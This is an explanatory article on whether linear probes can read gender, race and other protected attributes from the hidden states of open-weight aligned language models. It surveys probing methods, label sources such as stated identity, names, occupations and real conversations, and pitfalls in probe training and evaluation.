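# Linear readability of gender, ethnicity and other protected attributes in the hidden states of aligned language models

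## What it means to read a protected attribute from a hidden state

Given a text, a large language model computes the probability of each possible next word. Along the way, it produces long lists of numbers, which anyone with a copy of the model can record. The list for one word after a given stage of the computation is a *hidden state*. Fairness researchers ask whether hidden states reveal a person's *protected attributes*, meaning characteristics such as gender, race, ethnicity, age or religion that are covered by anti-discrimination law or policy. The standard test is to train a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to predict the attribute from the hidden states alone.

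Developers train chat models to avoid biased answers, and the usual benchmarks examine only the answers. A model could pass these benchmarks and still use an applicant's gender in its computations. Finding out whether it does takes several steps, and an early one is to test whether gender can be read from the hidden states.

### From a sentence to a score for the next word

A researcher can give the sentence "Maria applied for the accounting job" to gpt-oss-20b and record every hidden state. This is possible because the model has *open weights*, which means that its developer publishes its learned numbers for researchers to download. They can't record the hidden states of a model that is available only through a chat window.

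The software first cuts the sentence into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this vocabulary has 201,088 entries, and the model represents each token as a vector of 2,880 numbers. At the start, the vector for "job" is the same whoever the applicant is.

The vectors then pass through 24 *layers*, each with two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds an update to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector after layer 10 is the sum of the original vector and all the updates so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*, and hidden states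 are snapshots of it. Attention carries information about the name to the end of the sentence, so after a few layers the vector for "job" can differ between Maria's sentence and Mark's, although the word is identical.

After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The model then scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying this vector number by number with the token's stored vector and adding up the products. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, writes the score of token *i* as ℓᵢ = uᵢᵀh, where h is the hidden state and uᵢ is that token's stored vector. Another function turns the scores into probabilities. If the sentence continues with "because", the token "she" should now score well above "he".

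Only a small part of the hidden state is directly related to the choice of the next token. In eighteen open models, Guda found that on prompts with a one-word answer, the variation most closely related to the predicted token filled fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands. Disturbing the rest still damaged the output. A hidden state can therefore contain an attribute that does not show in the next word.

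Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a software library that many researchers use, which returns the initial vector and the state after each layer. For gpt-oss-20b, that makes 25 vectors per token. In a forum post, *Last layer hidden state*, a user of the older model GPT-2 asks whether the library takes the last vector before or after the final normalisation. The answer matters for a probe because normalisation divides each vector by its own size, and a linear classifier cannot undo a division that changes from text to text.

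OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models in stages, as most developers do. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the question "Which applicant should I interview?", a base model may add more questions. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful or biased answers. The result is an *aligned model*, which would answer the question or explain why it will not.

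### What the probe does, and how to read its score

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products, and predicts "woman" if the total exceeds a threshold. The language model stays unchanged. *Linear readability* is how well the probe predicts the attribute from hidden states it was not trained on. For instance, a probe trained on sentences about Maria and Mark has to succeed on sentences about Aisha and David.

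*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state differs between groups. Even a slight difference is enough, so readability is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on how it is measured.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | The chance that the probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other | Three women score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4; two men score 0.6 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.83 |
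| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision (the share of "woman" labels that are right) and recall (the share of women found) | Ten texts are by women. The probe labels eight texts "woman" and is right about six: precision 0.75, recall 0.60, F1 0.67 |
| Chance level | The score of a guesser who has no information about the individual text | 0.5 for AUC, whatever the sizes of the groups |

The chance level for accuracy, the share of correct predictions, depends on the data. In *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), men wrote 79% of the Reddit posts, so answering "man" every time would be right 79% of the time. Some studies report the area under a precision–recall curve, which looks similar to AUC but has a different chance level. Random guessing scores the group's share of the texts, so 0.5 can be a good score for a rare group.

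### Four claims that need separate evidence

"The model knows the applicant is a woman" can mean at least four things: that her gender is present in the input, that a linear probe can read it, that the model uses it, or that the output is biased. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) gives examples of all four from tests on four open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.

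Whether a protected attribute is present in the input depends only on the text. Some of the prompts stated the user's gender, race and class, and also mentioned a neighbour with different attributes, so that the probe had to learn which attributes belonged to whom. Other prompts gave only a name or an occupation, which suggests an attribute without settling it. A question about Python code may contain no evidence of the user's attributes.

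Readability is a property of the hidden states. When users stated their attributes, probes on the three larger models, including gpt-oss-20b, reached an AUC above 0.98. From first names alone, a probe on the French model Magistral predicted the gender that census records associate with the name, with an AUC of 0.989. But an attribute's presence in the text does not guarantee that a probe can read it. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) used the output vectors of OpenAI's embedding models to try to detect African-American English in tweets, and their classifiers did no better than guessing.

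To show that a model *uses* an attribute, a researcher has to change the hidden state and watch the output; a probe's score is not enough. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added a vector along the race direction while a model was guessing where a user's parents came from, and the guesses moved from Nigeria towards France. Using an attribute may also be harmless, as when a model correctly uses Maria's gender to refer to her as "she".

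Biased output can be observed without access to hidden states. GPT-5's weights are not public, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti observed that it refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", and that it picked the male-stereotyped occupation in 82.7% of cases when the user's stored preferences included sports associated with men.

Belrose and colleagues note that a model can use a concept only if its inputs and hidden states carry information about it. That information may not be encoded linearly, so a model may still use a concept that a linear probe fails to find. Biased output also does not prove that the model represents gender as a distinct quantity, since the model may be responding to the sports mentioned in its input.

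### Why the classifier is linear

Part of the case for linear probes comes from how transformers work. Elhage and colleagues point out that both parts of every layer begin by applying a linear map to the residual stream. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) quotes the argument that usually follows, which is that if a feature lies along a direction, a single neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step. On this view, a linear probe detects roughly what the next layer could pick up with little computation.

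John Hewitt disputes this in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He argues that starting with a linear map does not make a function linear, and that the feed-forward part applies a non-linear function straight afterwards. A later layer might well extract an attribute that no linear probe can find. Hewitt accepts linearity only in the step from the last layer to the next-token scores. Consistent with this, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves that a feature the model decodes through a linear map must lie in the same subspace in every context. The paper also describes an experiment that replaced the linear output step of a small transformer with a non-linear one. In some training runs, the model's internal vectors lacked the regular structure that a linear step would require, and linear probes reached only about 20% accuracy. Hewitt seems to be right about the middle layers,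 where the architecture makes linear structure plausible but does not require it.

The rest of the case is empirical and is known as the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks represent features as directions in the space of hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many supporting examples, including grammatical gender pairs, sentiment, political leaning and the latitude of cities. It separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the strong version is false. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it allows any particular feature to be nonlinear.

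A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. In an experiment the survey describes, on a small model trained on records of Othello games, linear probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The survey also notes that the theory predicts linear structure at the final layer, but experiments tend to find it most clearly in the middle layers, a discrepancy that remains unexplained.

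Schröder and colleagues trained linear classifiers and small non-linear networks to predict protected attributes from the last hidden states of eleven model families, using eight datasets. The linear classifiers did better overall, but by a negligible margin. The non-linear networks did better on the tweets in dialect, on Jigsaw, a large set of online comments, and on a few models. A linear probe is therefore a sensible first choice, but its failure to find an attribute is poor evidence that the attribute is absent. A linear probe's limited power is also useful, because a more powerful classifier might learn to infer the attribute itself and score highly for reasons that have little to do with the model.

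One complication concerns what the probe's weights represent. Garg and colleagues treat the hidden state as a sum of features, h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zⱼ is the strength of feature *j* and aⱼ is its direction. A gender probe with weights b then returns

b·h = z_gender (b·a_gender) + Σ zⱼ (b·aⱼ), summed over all the other features.

The second term is interference. If b overlaps with the direction for "nurse", the score for "woman" rises whenever a nurse appears, whether the nurse is a man or a woman. A probe free of interference needs weights at right angles to every other feature's direction, and those weights may point in a quite different direction from a_gender, the direction in which the model stores gender. When *k* features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed for linear reading without interference grows roughly with *k*², compared with roughly *k* for the best non-linear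 method.

### From word vectors to hidden states

Researchers found gender directions in word embeddings before chat models existed. A word embedding gives each word the same vector in every context, and "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, placed occupations along the line from "he" to "she" in a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News. "Maestro" and "skipper" were near the "he" end, and "homemaker" and "nurse" were near the "she" end. The positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was. Single word pairs are noisy, partly because "man" has several meanings, so they combined the differences from ten pairs and extracted the main direction of variation. They then debiased the embedding by removing each gender-neutral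 word's component along that direction.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much gender information this left behind. They took the 5,000 words most biased towards either gender before debiasing, trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of them, and predicted the original bias of the other 4,000 with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before debiasing. For a second method, which built debiasing into training, accuracy was 96.53%. Their classifier could draw curved boundaries, so these numbers do not measure linear readability. A test that comes closer sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters by nearest centre, which amounts to drawing a flat boundary, and the clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time. Removing one gender direction had left others that a linear rule could still use.

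Lauscher and colleagues extended the question to transformers, and from the gender of words to the gender and age of a text's author. They averaged the hidden states of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two families of pretrained models, over each text. With the larger version of RoBERTa, the F1 for gender was about 81% for public figures writing on Facebook, but averaged about 57% for members of Congress on the same site. Higher layers tended to do better, though one DeBERTa model often showed the reverse. The probe was a small two-layer network, so this work doesn't test linear readability either, and none of the models had alignment training.

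### The question in its exact form

Whether language models encode gender has no single answer. Results differ by more than twenty points between two kinds of Facebook post, for example. Lee and colleagues propose that any such claim should specify the model, the place in the model, the feature, and the distribution of texts. They count the feature as linearly represented if some linear map of the hidden state predicts it, over those texts, with an average error within a tolerance stated in advance.

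For the job applicant, we might ask whether a linear probe on gpt-oss-20b can tell women from men when applications give a first name and no other clue to gender. The probe would use the last token's hidden state after layer 24, before the final normalisation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reported an AUC above 0.98 for that model, but for users who stated their gender, and at whichever layer worked best.

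## Choosing the prompts and the labels

The choice of text can determine whether a probe looks almost perfect or hardly better than guessing, as two experiments on the same aligned model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, show. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on greetings such as "Hi, I'm a woman", and accuracy reached 100%. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on real conversations between people and chatbots, and the best macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each group) was only about 0.4.

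A researcher also has to decide what counts as the correct label for each prompt. "Hi, I'm a woman" states the speaker's gender. For "Hi, I'm Andrea", the label has to come from outside the text, perhaps from Andrea or from census data, which describe the name rather than the person using it.

### Stated identity and family words

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which the user states their gender, race and economic class. The dialogues covered the combinations of two genders, two races (Black and White) and two classes (rich and poor) equally often. A typical opening was "Hi there, I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." The labels come from these scripted statements, so they can't be wrong about a real person.

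Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added 500 ordinary questions that disclosed nothing about the user, and translated a quarter of all the prompts into ten languages. They trained a separate linear classifier for each attribute and layer, using the hidden state of the last token. For gender, race and class, the AUC was above 0.98 in the three larger models (Magistral 24B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 14B) and above 0.92 in the much smaller OLMo2-1B. The classifiers still did well when the user had stated the attributes several messages earlier, and on confusing sentences such as "I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy".

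Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández covered a wider range, with 13 groups across age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. Their perfect scores are less impressive given how they trained and tested the probes. They trained the gender probe on 882 greetings that contained only 21 different descriptions, such as "a woman", "an uncle" and "a non-binary parent". Cross-validation, their test method, repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest, so the same descriptions could easily appear in both the training and test data. They also added an unfinished sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", and read the hidden state at its end, where the model is about to produce the answer.

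Their probes also had a "no information" class, which they trained on greetings such as "Hello, can I ask you some questions?" A probe with only the classes "man" and "woman" must output one of them even for a question about Python code. With a third class, a researcher can check whether the probe detects gender in text that contains no information about it.

Family words indicate gender almost as clearly as a direct statement. If a user writes "as a father", the label follows from the meaning of the word. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti treated such phrases as implicit cues, and their probes, trained on direct statements, did about as well on them. But Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández counted "an aunt" and "a husband" as explicit descriptions. Results for "implicit cues" in one paper and "explicit cues" in another may therefore concern the same words.

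Family words can also reveal an attribute of someone other than the user. "My wife" gives the wife's gender, but labeling the user a man assumes that the couple is heterosexual. In one of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's test prompts, a pregnant user describes a Black man giving up his seat for her. The probe had to attribute the pregnancy to the user and the race to the stranger.

### Names

A label based on a name is a statistic about everyone who shares that name. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used US Census records to find the 50 most common first names for each gender, and the 50 most common last names among Black people and among White people. They put each name into 25 short messages, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". They then applied the probes trained on stated identity, without retraining them. Magistral's AUC on this test was 0.989 for gender and 0.984 for race, and the other three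 models showed the same pattern. A probe trained on statements can succeed on names only if a name moves the hidden state in much the same direction as a statement does.

The label "male" for Connor means only that most Connors in the records are male, and nobody asked any particular Connor about their gender. Researchers also tend to pick names that make the test easy. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) accepted a name only if at least 90% of the people with that name in North Carolina's voter records belonged to the intended group. If the share is exactly 90%, a probe that matches every label is still wrong about one in ten people with that name. The test gives no result for names below the threshold.

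*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) describes a dilemma in labeling ambiguous names. Leaving them out changes which people the study represents, while giving everyone called Alex the majority label produces systematic errors. The paper also cites a comparison of name-based tools with the self-reported identities of nearly 20,000 people who had written social science articles. The tools misclassified people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55–75% of the time, but were wrong about white, Chinese and Korean people less than 10% of the time.

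Self-reported race is a more demanding test than census majorities. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, prompted models to infer race from names in Florida and North Carolina voter files, where voters had reported their own race. The best accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for a standard method that combines surname and address. Accuracy can't be compared directly with the AUC of 0.984, but the gap suggests how much less predictable race is when the label comes from the person rather than the name.

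The rest of the message also affects how accurately probes can predict gender from a name. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports accuracy of at most 71.7% for probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when the name appeared only as a sign-off. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used messages that contained little besides the name.

Asking a model about a user's race can give a very different result from probing its hidden states. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models whether a user was Black or White, with "Unknown" as a third option. Llama 3.1 8B identified Black users in 99.4% of cases when the prompt stated their race. When the prompt gave only a typically Black first name, the rate was 4.7% to 11.2%, depending on the list of names. These results are compatible with a high AUC, because a model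 can rank the names correctly and still answer "White" nearly every time.

### Occupations and tastes

Occupations and hobbies are linked to protected attributes only by degree, so probes are evaluated on them with correlations instead of classification scores. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti selected 50 occupations from US labour statistics and wrote 25 messages for each, in which a user mentioned the job and nothing else about themselves. They compared the output of the gender probe with the share of women in the occupation. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree completely, was 0.866 for Qwen, 0.823 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.785 for Magistral. The class probe's output correlated less strongly with hourly wages, at 0.701 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen.

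These correlations measure agreement with a statistic about the workforce, which may not match a particular user's gender. When a male nurse writes "I'm a nurse", for example, a hidden state closer to "woman" improves the correlation but makes the reading of his gender less accurate.

For tastes, the labels came from a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, including sports, foods and vehicles, as more masculine or feminine, more Black or White, and richer or poorer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took pairs of items that the respondents had clearly distinguished and checked whether the probe ordered them the same way. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe agreed with the respondents on 80.3% of pairs for gender and race and 68.3% for class, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied widely, and the probe ordered every pair of names correctly by race but only 51.2% of pairs of clothes by class. In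 OLMo, whose training data is public, the gender reading for an occupation correlated at 0.795 with the share of women among the people doing that job in the training text.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández built conversations from such tastes. They collected 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, mostly from 141 social science articles that linked them to a demographic group. A simulated user gave a neutral greeting and then mentioned six of these items, one per message, such as miso soup for the "Asian" label. The probe on Gemma 2 9B predicted "Asian" in 7.4% of conversations with neutral items and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian items. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were zero and 24.6%.

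In neutral conversations, the OLMo probe kept predicting the "no information" class, and the Llama probe mostly did. Gemma's probe became more erratic as the conversation went on, and for age both Gemma's and Llama's drifted towards "child". The probes had learned only from greetings, so later in a conversation they may have been partly detecting the change in the kind of text. The rise from 7.4% to 98.8% is better evidence than 98.8% alone, because the neutral conversations went through the same change in text.

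When non-binary users mentioned stereotypically male or female interests, or white users' conversations contained stereotypes of another race, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the one the user had stated. Its predictions matched the stereotype in 56.4–74.2% of these conversations and the user's statement in 23.9–39.3%.

Language and country of origin are other indirect cues. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) used sentences from real clinical notes that annotators had labelled by race. Some mentioned race directly ("Pt is 42 yo AA female"), while others only hinted at it ("Pt required a Spanish interpreter"). The probes used final-layer states averaged over all tokens. The paper calls these residual-stream states, which suggests that they were taken before the final normalisation. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 94.0% for direct mentions and 80.5%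 for indirect ones.

The indirect sentences also changed what the probe learned. Russian was the most frequent language among the White patients in that set. When Hu and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens closest to the probe's "White" direction, they found "Russia", "Moscow" and "Putin". The probe for "White" had largely learned to recognise references to Russia and Eastern Europe.

### Ordinary conversation

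People rarely tell a chatbot their gender. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third contained personal information, but only about one message in a thousand disclosed the user's gender. Weeber and colleagues therefore consider human-written chat histories the most realistic cue and explicit statements among the least realistic.

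Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues tested this kind of text with two public datasets. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries. Its organisers asked participants to discuss values or controversial subjects in some conversations and left the topic open in others. The researchers also used 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, by 1,220 people in India and the United States. Participants in both datasets reported their own gender, ethnicity, age and other attributes, so the labels describe the person regardless of what they chose to write about.

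They trained probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, again using the last token. No participant appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could not score well by recognising someone's style. In some of the later layers, the probes usually beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common group, but their scores were low. With all groups included, the highest macro F1 was about 0.4, and most scores for Gemma on Community Alignment were below 0.3. With two groups of equal size, where guessing gives 0.5, the highest was about 0.7. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict, so these maximums probably overstate how well the probes predicted gender and ethnicity.

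Prompting a stronger model did not help much. Kimi K2.6 read the PRISM conversations and predicted each user's gender, ethnicity and other attributes. Its F1 for gender, computed over all conversations together, was 0.586, compared with 0.498 for always answering with the most common gender. Its F1 for ethnicity was 0.684, lower than the 0.732 for always answering with the most common ethnicity.

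PRISM conversations reveal more about the participants than Community Alignment conversations do. In about three quarters of the Community Alignment conversations, the participant received an opening prompt from a fixed list of 560, so the first message contained no evidence about who was typing. PRISM participants had more freedom, and their topics differed by group. Women more often discussed cooking and travel, and men more often discussed machine learning. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues see topics as partial proxies for demographics, and a probe that separates men from women slightly better than chance may be detecting little more than topic.

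Many of the high probe scores reported for conversations come from role-played ones. In one widely cited dataset, language models wrote both sides of each conversation, playing users with assigned attributes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a baseline that uses only the words does about as well on this dataset as the published probes.

Longer histories may contain more evidence. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users described their own gender, age, religion, ethnicity or family role, and gave the remaining history to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model predicted the gender recorded by the donation platform with an F1 of 0.76, weighted by the number of users of each gender. It identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, because it tended to take technical topics as a sign that the user was a man. Since they prompted the model and did not train a probe, their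 result shows that long histories contain usable evidence but does not locate it in the hidden states.

### Why the results are compatible

The difference between Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results and those of Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues does not mean that only the first study found gender in the hidden states. The choice of model cannot explain the whole difference, since Llama 3.1 8B produced both perfect scores on greetings and poor scores on real conversations. Conversation length is not a good explanation either, because when users stated their attributes at the start, Llama's probes were still more than 90% accurate after six further rounds. Length does matter in weaker models, and in OLMo 2 7B the accuracy for age fell to 67%.

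The better explanation is that most real conversations contain little evidence of the user's attributes, and a probe can't recover information the model never received. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, in a different collection of social posts without demographic labels, human annotators thought they could infer the writer's gender in only 18.3% of posts. If the share of test examples with such evidence is that small, even an excellent probe has to guess most of the time.

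The way labels are assigned widens the gap in probe accuracy between synthetic and real conversations. In a synthetic dialogue, the researcher chooses the label and then writes text to match it, so every text labelled "female" contains some cue to that label. In PRISM, the label describes the actual participant, so if a woman asks only about tax law and the probe predicts "man", the prediction is scored as an error. Stereotyped cues can raise the score on synthetic data. If a simulated user is labelled male for liking beer, a probe that predicts "male" is scored as correct for making the same association as the researchers.

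Part of the gap also comes from the measures. An AUC of 0.98 and a macro F1 of 0.4 are on different scales, and the 0.4 comes from choosing among several groups of very unequal size. The balanced two-group tests give a fairer comparison, but their results of about 0.7 are still far below the near-perfect results for stated identity, so part of the gap does come from the texts.

The studies support the claim that a linear probe can usually read gender or race from these models' hidden states when the text contains clear evidence of it. They do not show that the models reliably represent these attributes for every user after a short chat. A direct test would add a sentence such as "I'm a woman" to half of the PRISM conversations and apply the same probe to both halves. Much higher accuracy on the half with the added sentence would confirm that missing evidence had limited the probe.

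### Which groups the labels allow

Most tests treat gender as binary, and how they can include non-binary people depends on the cue. When the prompt states the user's identity, it is easy to write "I'm a non-binary person". For cues based on tastes, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández found no items in the literature that are stereotyped as non-binary. For names, Weeber and colleagues first chose gender-neutral ones for their non-binary users, then renamed the category "unisex" because someone called Alex is not necessarily non-binary. Gautam and colleagues note that name-based classifiers misclassify non-binary people almost 100% of the time, mostly because their designers never included the category.

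Race and ethnicity raise a similar difficulty. A Black/White probe learns only one boundary and must classify Asian and Hispanic users as one or the other. Adding groups lowers the chance level and makes more kinds of error possible. Hu and colleagues trained probes with four groups (Asian, Black, Latino and Native American) on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic statements, and reached 75–78% accuracy. Those labels record the group each statement insults, so the result concerns people in the text and not its author. In the clinical notes, they had to drop whole categories because only three patients were labeled Native American or Alaska Native, and none were labeled Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander.

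The categories and the statistics behind them are mostly American. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, and many Chinese names lose any link with gender when written in the Latin alphabet. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti translated the prompts, but this did not solve the problem because their name lists, wages and survey ratings still came from the United States. They found that the French and Chinese models had also learned American associations, but did not test for French or Chinese associations. Zaman and Garimella found that Llama often placed users from Nigeria and Pakistan in the United States or Britain, partly because the users wrote fluent English.

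Unequal group sizes affect F1 as well as accuracy. In the study by Zaman and Garimella, 697 of the 1,057 users were men. A classifier that ignored the text and always answered "man" would be right 66% of the time. It would have an F1 of 0.79 for men and zero for women, which gives a macro F1 of 0.40, or 0.52 if each gender is weighted by its size.

When labels are imbalanced, which of two cues seems easier to read can depend on the metric. On the clinical notes, the probe for Mistral 7B had higher accuracy for direct mentions of race than for indirect ones (90.7% versus 75.9%) but lower macro F1 (0.70 versus 0.74). For direct mentions, high accuracy on the largest group hid poor results on a smaller one.

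Balancing the groups removes this problem but can exclude some participants. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues discarded conversations at random until two groups were the same size, which left out non-binary participants and everyone who was neither Black nor white. For age in PRISM, they compared people aged 18–24 with those over 55, which is easier than classifying people between those ages. They reported both versions, so readers can see how much of a score depends on such choices. Tonneau and colleagues similarly recommend reporting a separate result for each kind of cue instead of one pooled value.

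| Cue | Source of the label | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | The researchers' own sentence | AUC above 0.98 in three models and above 0.92 in OLMo2-1B (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) |
| Family words | The meaning of the word | About as high as for stated identity (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) |
| Names | The majority in US Census records | AUC 0.989 for gender and 0.984 for race in Magistral (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) |
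| Occupations | US workforce statistics | Rank correlation of 0.79–0.87 with the share of women, in three models (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) |
| Tastes | Survey ratings | 80% of pairs in the right order for gender and race in gpt-oss-20b (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) |
| Ordinary conversation | The participants' own answers | Macro F1 of at most about 0.4 with all groups and 0.7 with two balanced groups (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues) |

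## Training the linear probe

Once every text has a label, training the probes takes little computing. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, tested six open models for gender, race, religion and age, including the aligned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Running 5,440 prompts through each model took about ten minutes in total on one graphics card, and an ordinary processor trained the probes in several hours. The usual procedure has five steps:

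1. Run each text through the model once, without generating a reply, and store one vector per text and layer.
2. Divide the texts into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate on the training part alone, and use them to rescale both parts.
4. Fit one probe per layer to the training vectors and their labels.
5. Score each probe on the held-out vectors.

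For 2,500 texts, gpt-oss-20b produces 2,500 × 25 × 2,880 = 180 million numbers, or about 360 megabytes at two bytes each. Many studies repeat steps 2 to 5 as cross-validation, usually splitting the data into five parts and holding out each part once.

### Which vector to store

A text of 100 tokens has 100 vectors at every layer, but the probe takes only one as input. Most researchers use either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens.

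Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text, as *Structured but Silent* (2026) points out. But that state may not encode the writer's gender if gender doesn't help to predict the next token. The average of all the tokens' hidden states always includes the vector for "she", wherever the word appears, though in a text of 100 tokens that vector has a weight of only one hundredth.

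Whether a probe works better on the average of the tokens' hidden states or on the last token's hidden state depends on the texts. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared the two on small Gemma models. The average usually won on one collection of datasets, which includes the online biographies of Bias in Bios, and the last token usually won on another. The group also trained an "attention probe", which learns how much weight to give each token. On the biographies, this probe gave weight to gender-related words.

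Averaging over tokens instead of using only the last token can make little difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, trained probes for truthfulness and sentiment on three aligned models. Averaging lowered the AUC for truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016. It raised the AUC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They suggest that averaging does not harm sentiment probes because sentiment is spread over a whole review. Scoring every token with the last-token probe and keeping the highest score was worse for both concepts in all three models, by up to 0.10.

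A third option is to choose the last token, as Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández did with their unfinished sentence about the user's gender. They inserted the same words at later points in a conversation without keeping them in the history. A probe at that position shows what the model computes about gender when prompted to guess it, which may be more than it computes while answering a question on Python.

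For the last layer, it also matters whether the stored vector is taken before or after the final normalisation. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, checked the Hugging Face library's source code and found that, in the version used, the last vector was taken after normalisation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average vector length fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28.

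### Chat template or plain text

In normal use, an aligned model receives each message inside a *chat template*, fixed markers that show who is speaking and where the reply begins. *Structured but Silent* used each model's own template, while Sadeghi and Becker used plain text. With a template, the last token is the same marker for every text, so the probe can't pick up differences between final words. An advantage of plain text is that it also works with base models.

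The training and test texts should share the same format. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe scored 0.77 to 0.83 under the prompt it was trained on, but 0.16 to 0.73 when the prompt was adapted. Padding the original prompt to the same length also lowered the scores, so the new instructions were not the only cause. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a similar drop in networks with random weights, where probes were 20.6–28.9% accurate on new text with numbered sentences and 11.1–12.2% on the same text without the numbers. According to the paper, such a failure does not prove that the information is missing. Neither experiment concerned gender or ethnicity, but a gender probe trained on plain sentences and tested on templated chats would face the same problem.

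Many templates already include a start-of-text marker, and the tokenizer may add a second one, an error that is easy to miss. Yen found this error in a test on a Mistral model, where a probe for a different concept had scored an AUC of 0.534, close to chance. Correcting the error changed both the score and the layer that the procedure selected.

### Keeping names, templates and people apart

The held-out texts have to differ from the training texts in any feature the probe should not rely on. If "Maria" appears in both sets, the probe can score well by recognising that name, so all texts containing it should go in the same set. Texts that share a sentence template should also be kept together, as should everything one person wrote in real conversations.

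Keeping both names and templates separate between the training and test sets reduces the number of usable texts. Suppose a researcher combines 50 names with 25 templates, which makes 1,250 texts, and holds out 10 names and 5 templates. The test set then has 50 texts and the training set has 800. The other 400 have to be left out because they combine a training name with a held-out template, or the reverse.

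A careless train/test split can inflate a probe's accuracy. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes to sort a model's vocabulary into categories of meaning. One small category had 24 tokens from only 14 words, because the vocabulary lists variants of a word, such as a capitalised form, as separate tokens. Accuracy was above chance when variants of the same word could appear in both the training and test sets, but exactly 0.500 when each word's variants were kept in the same set.

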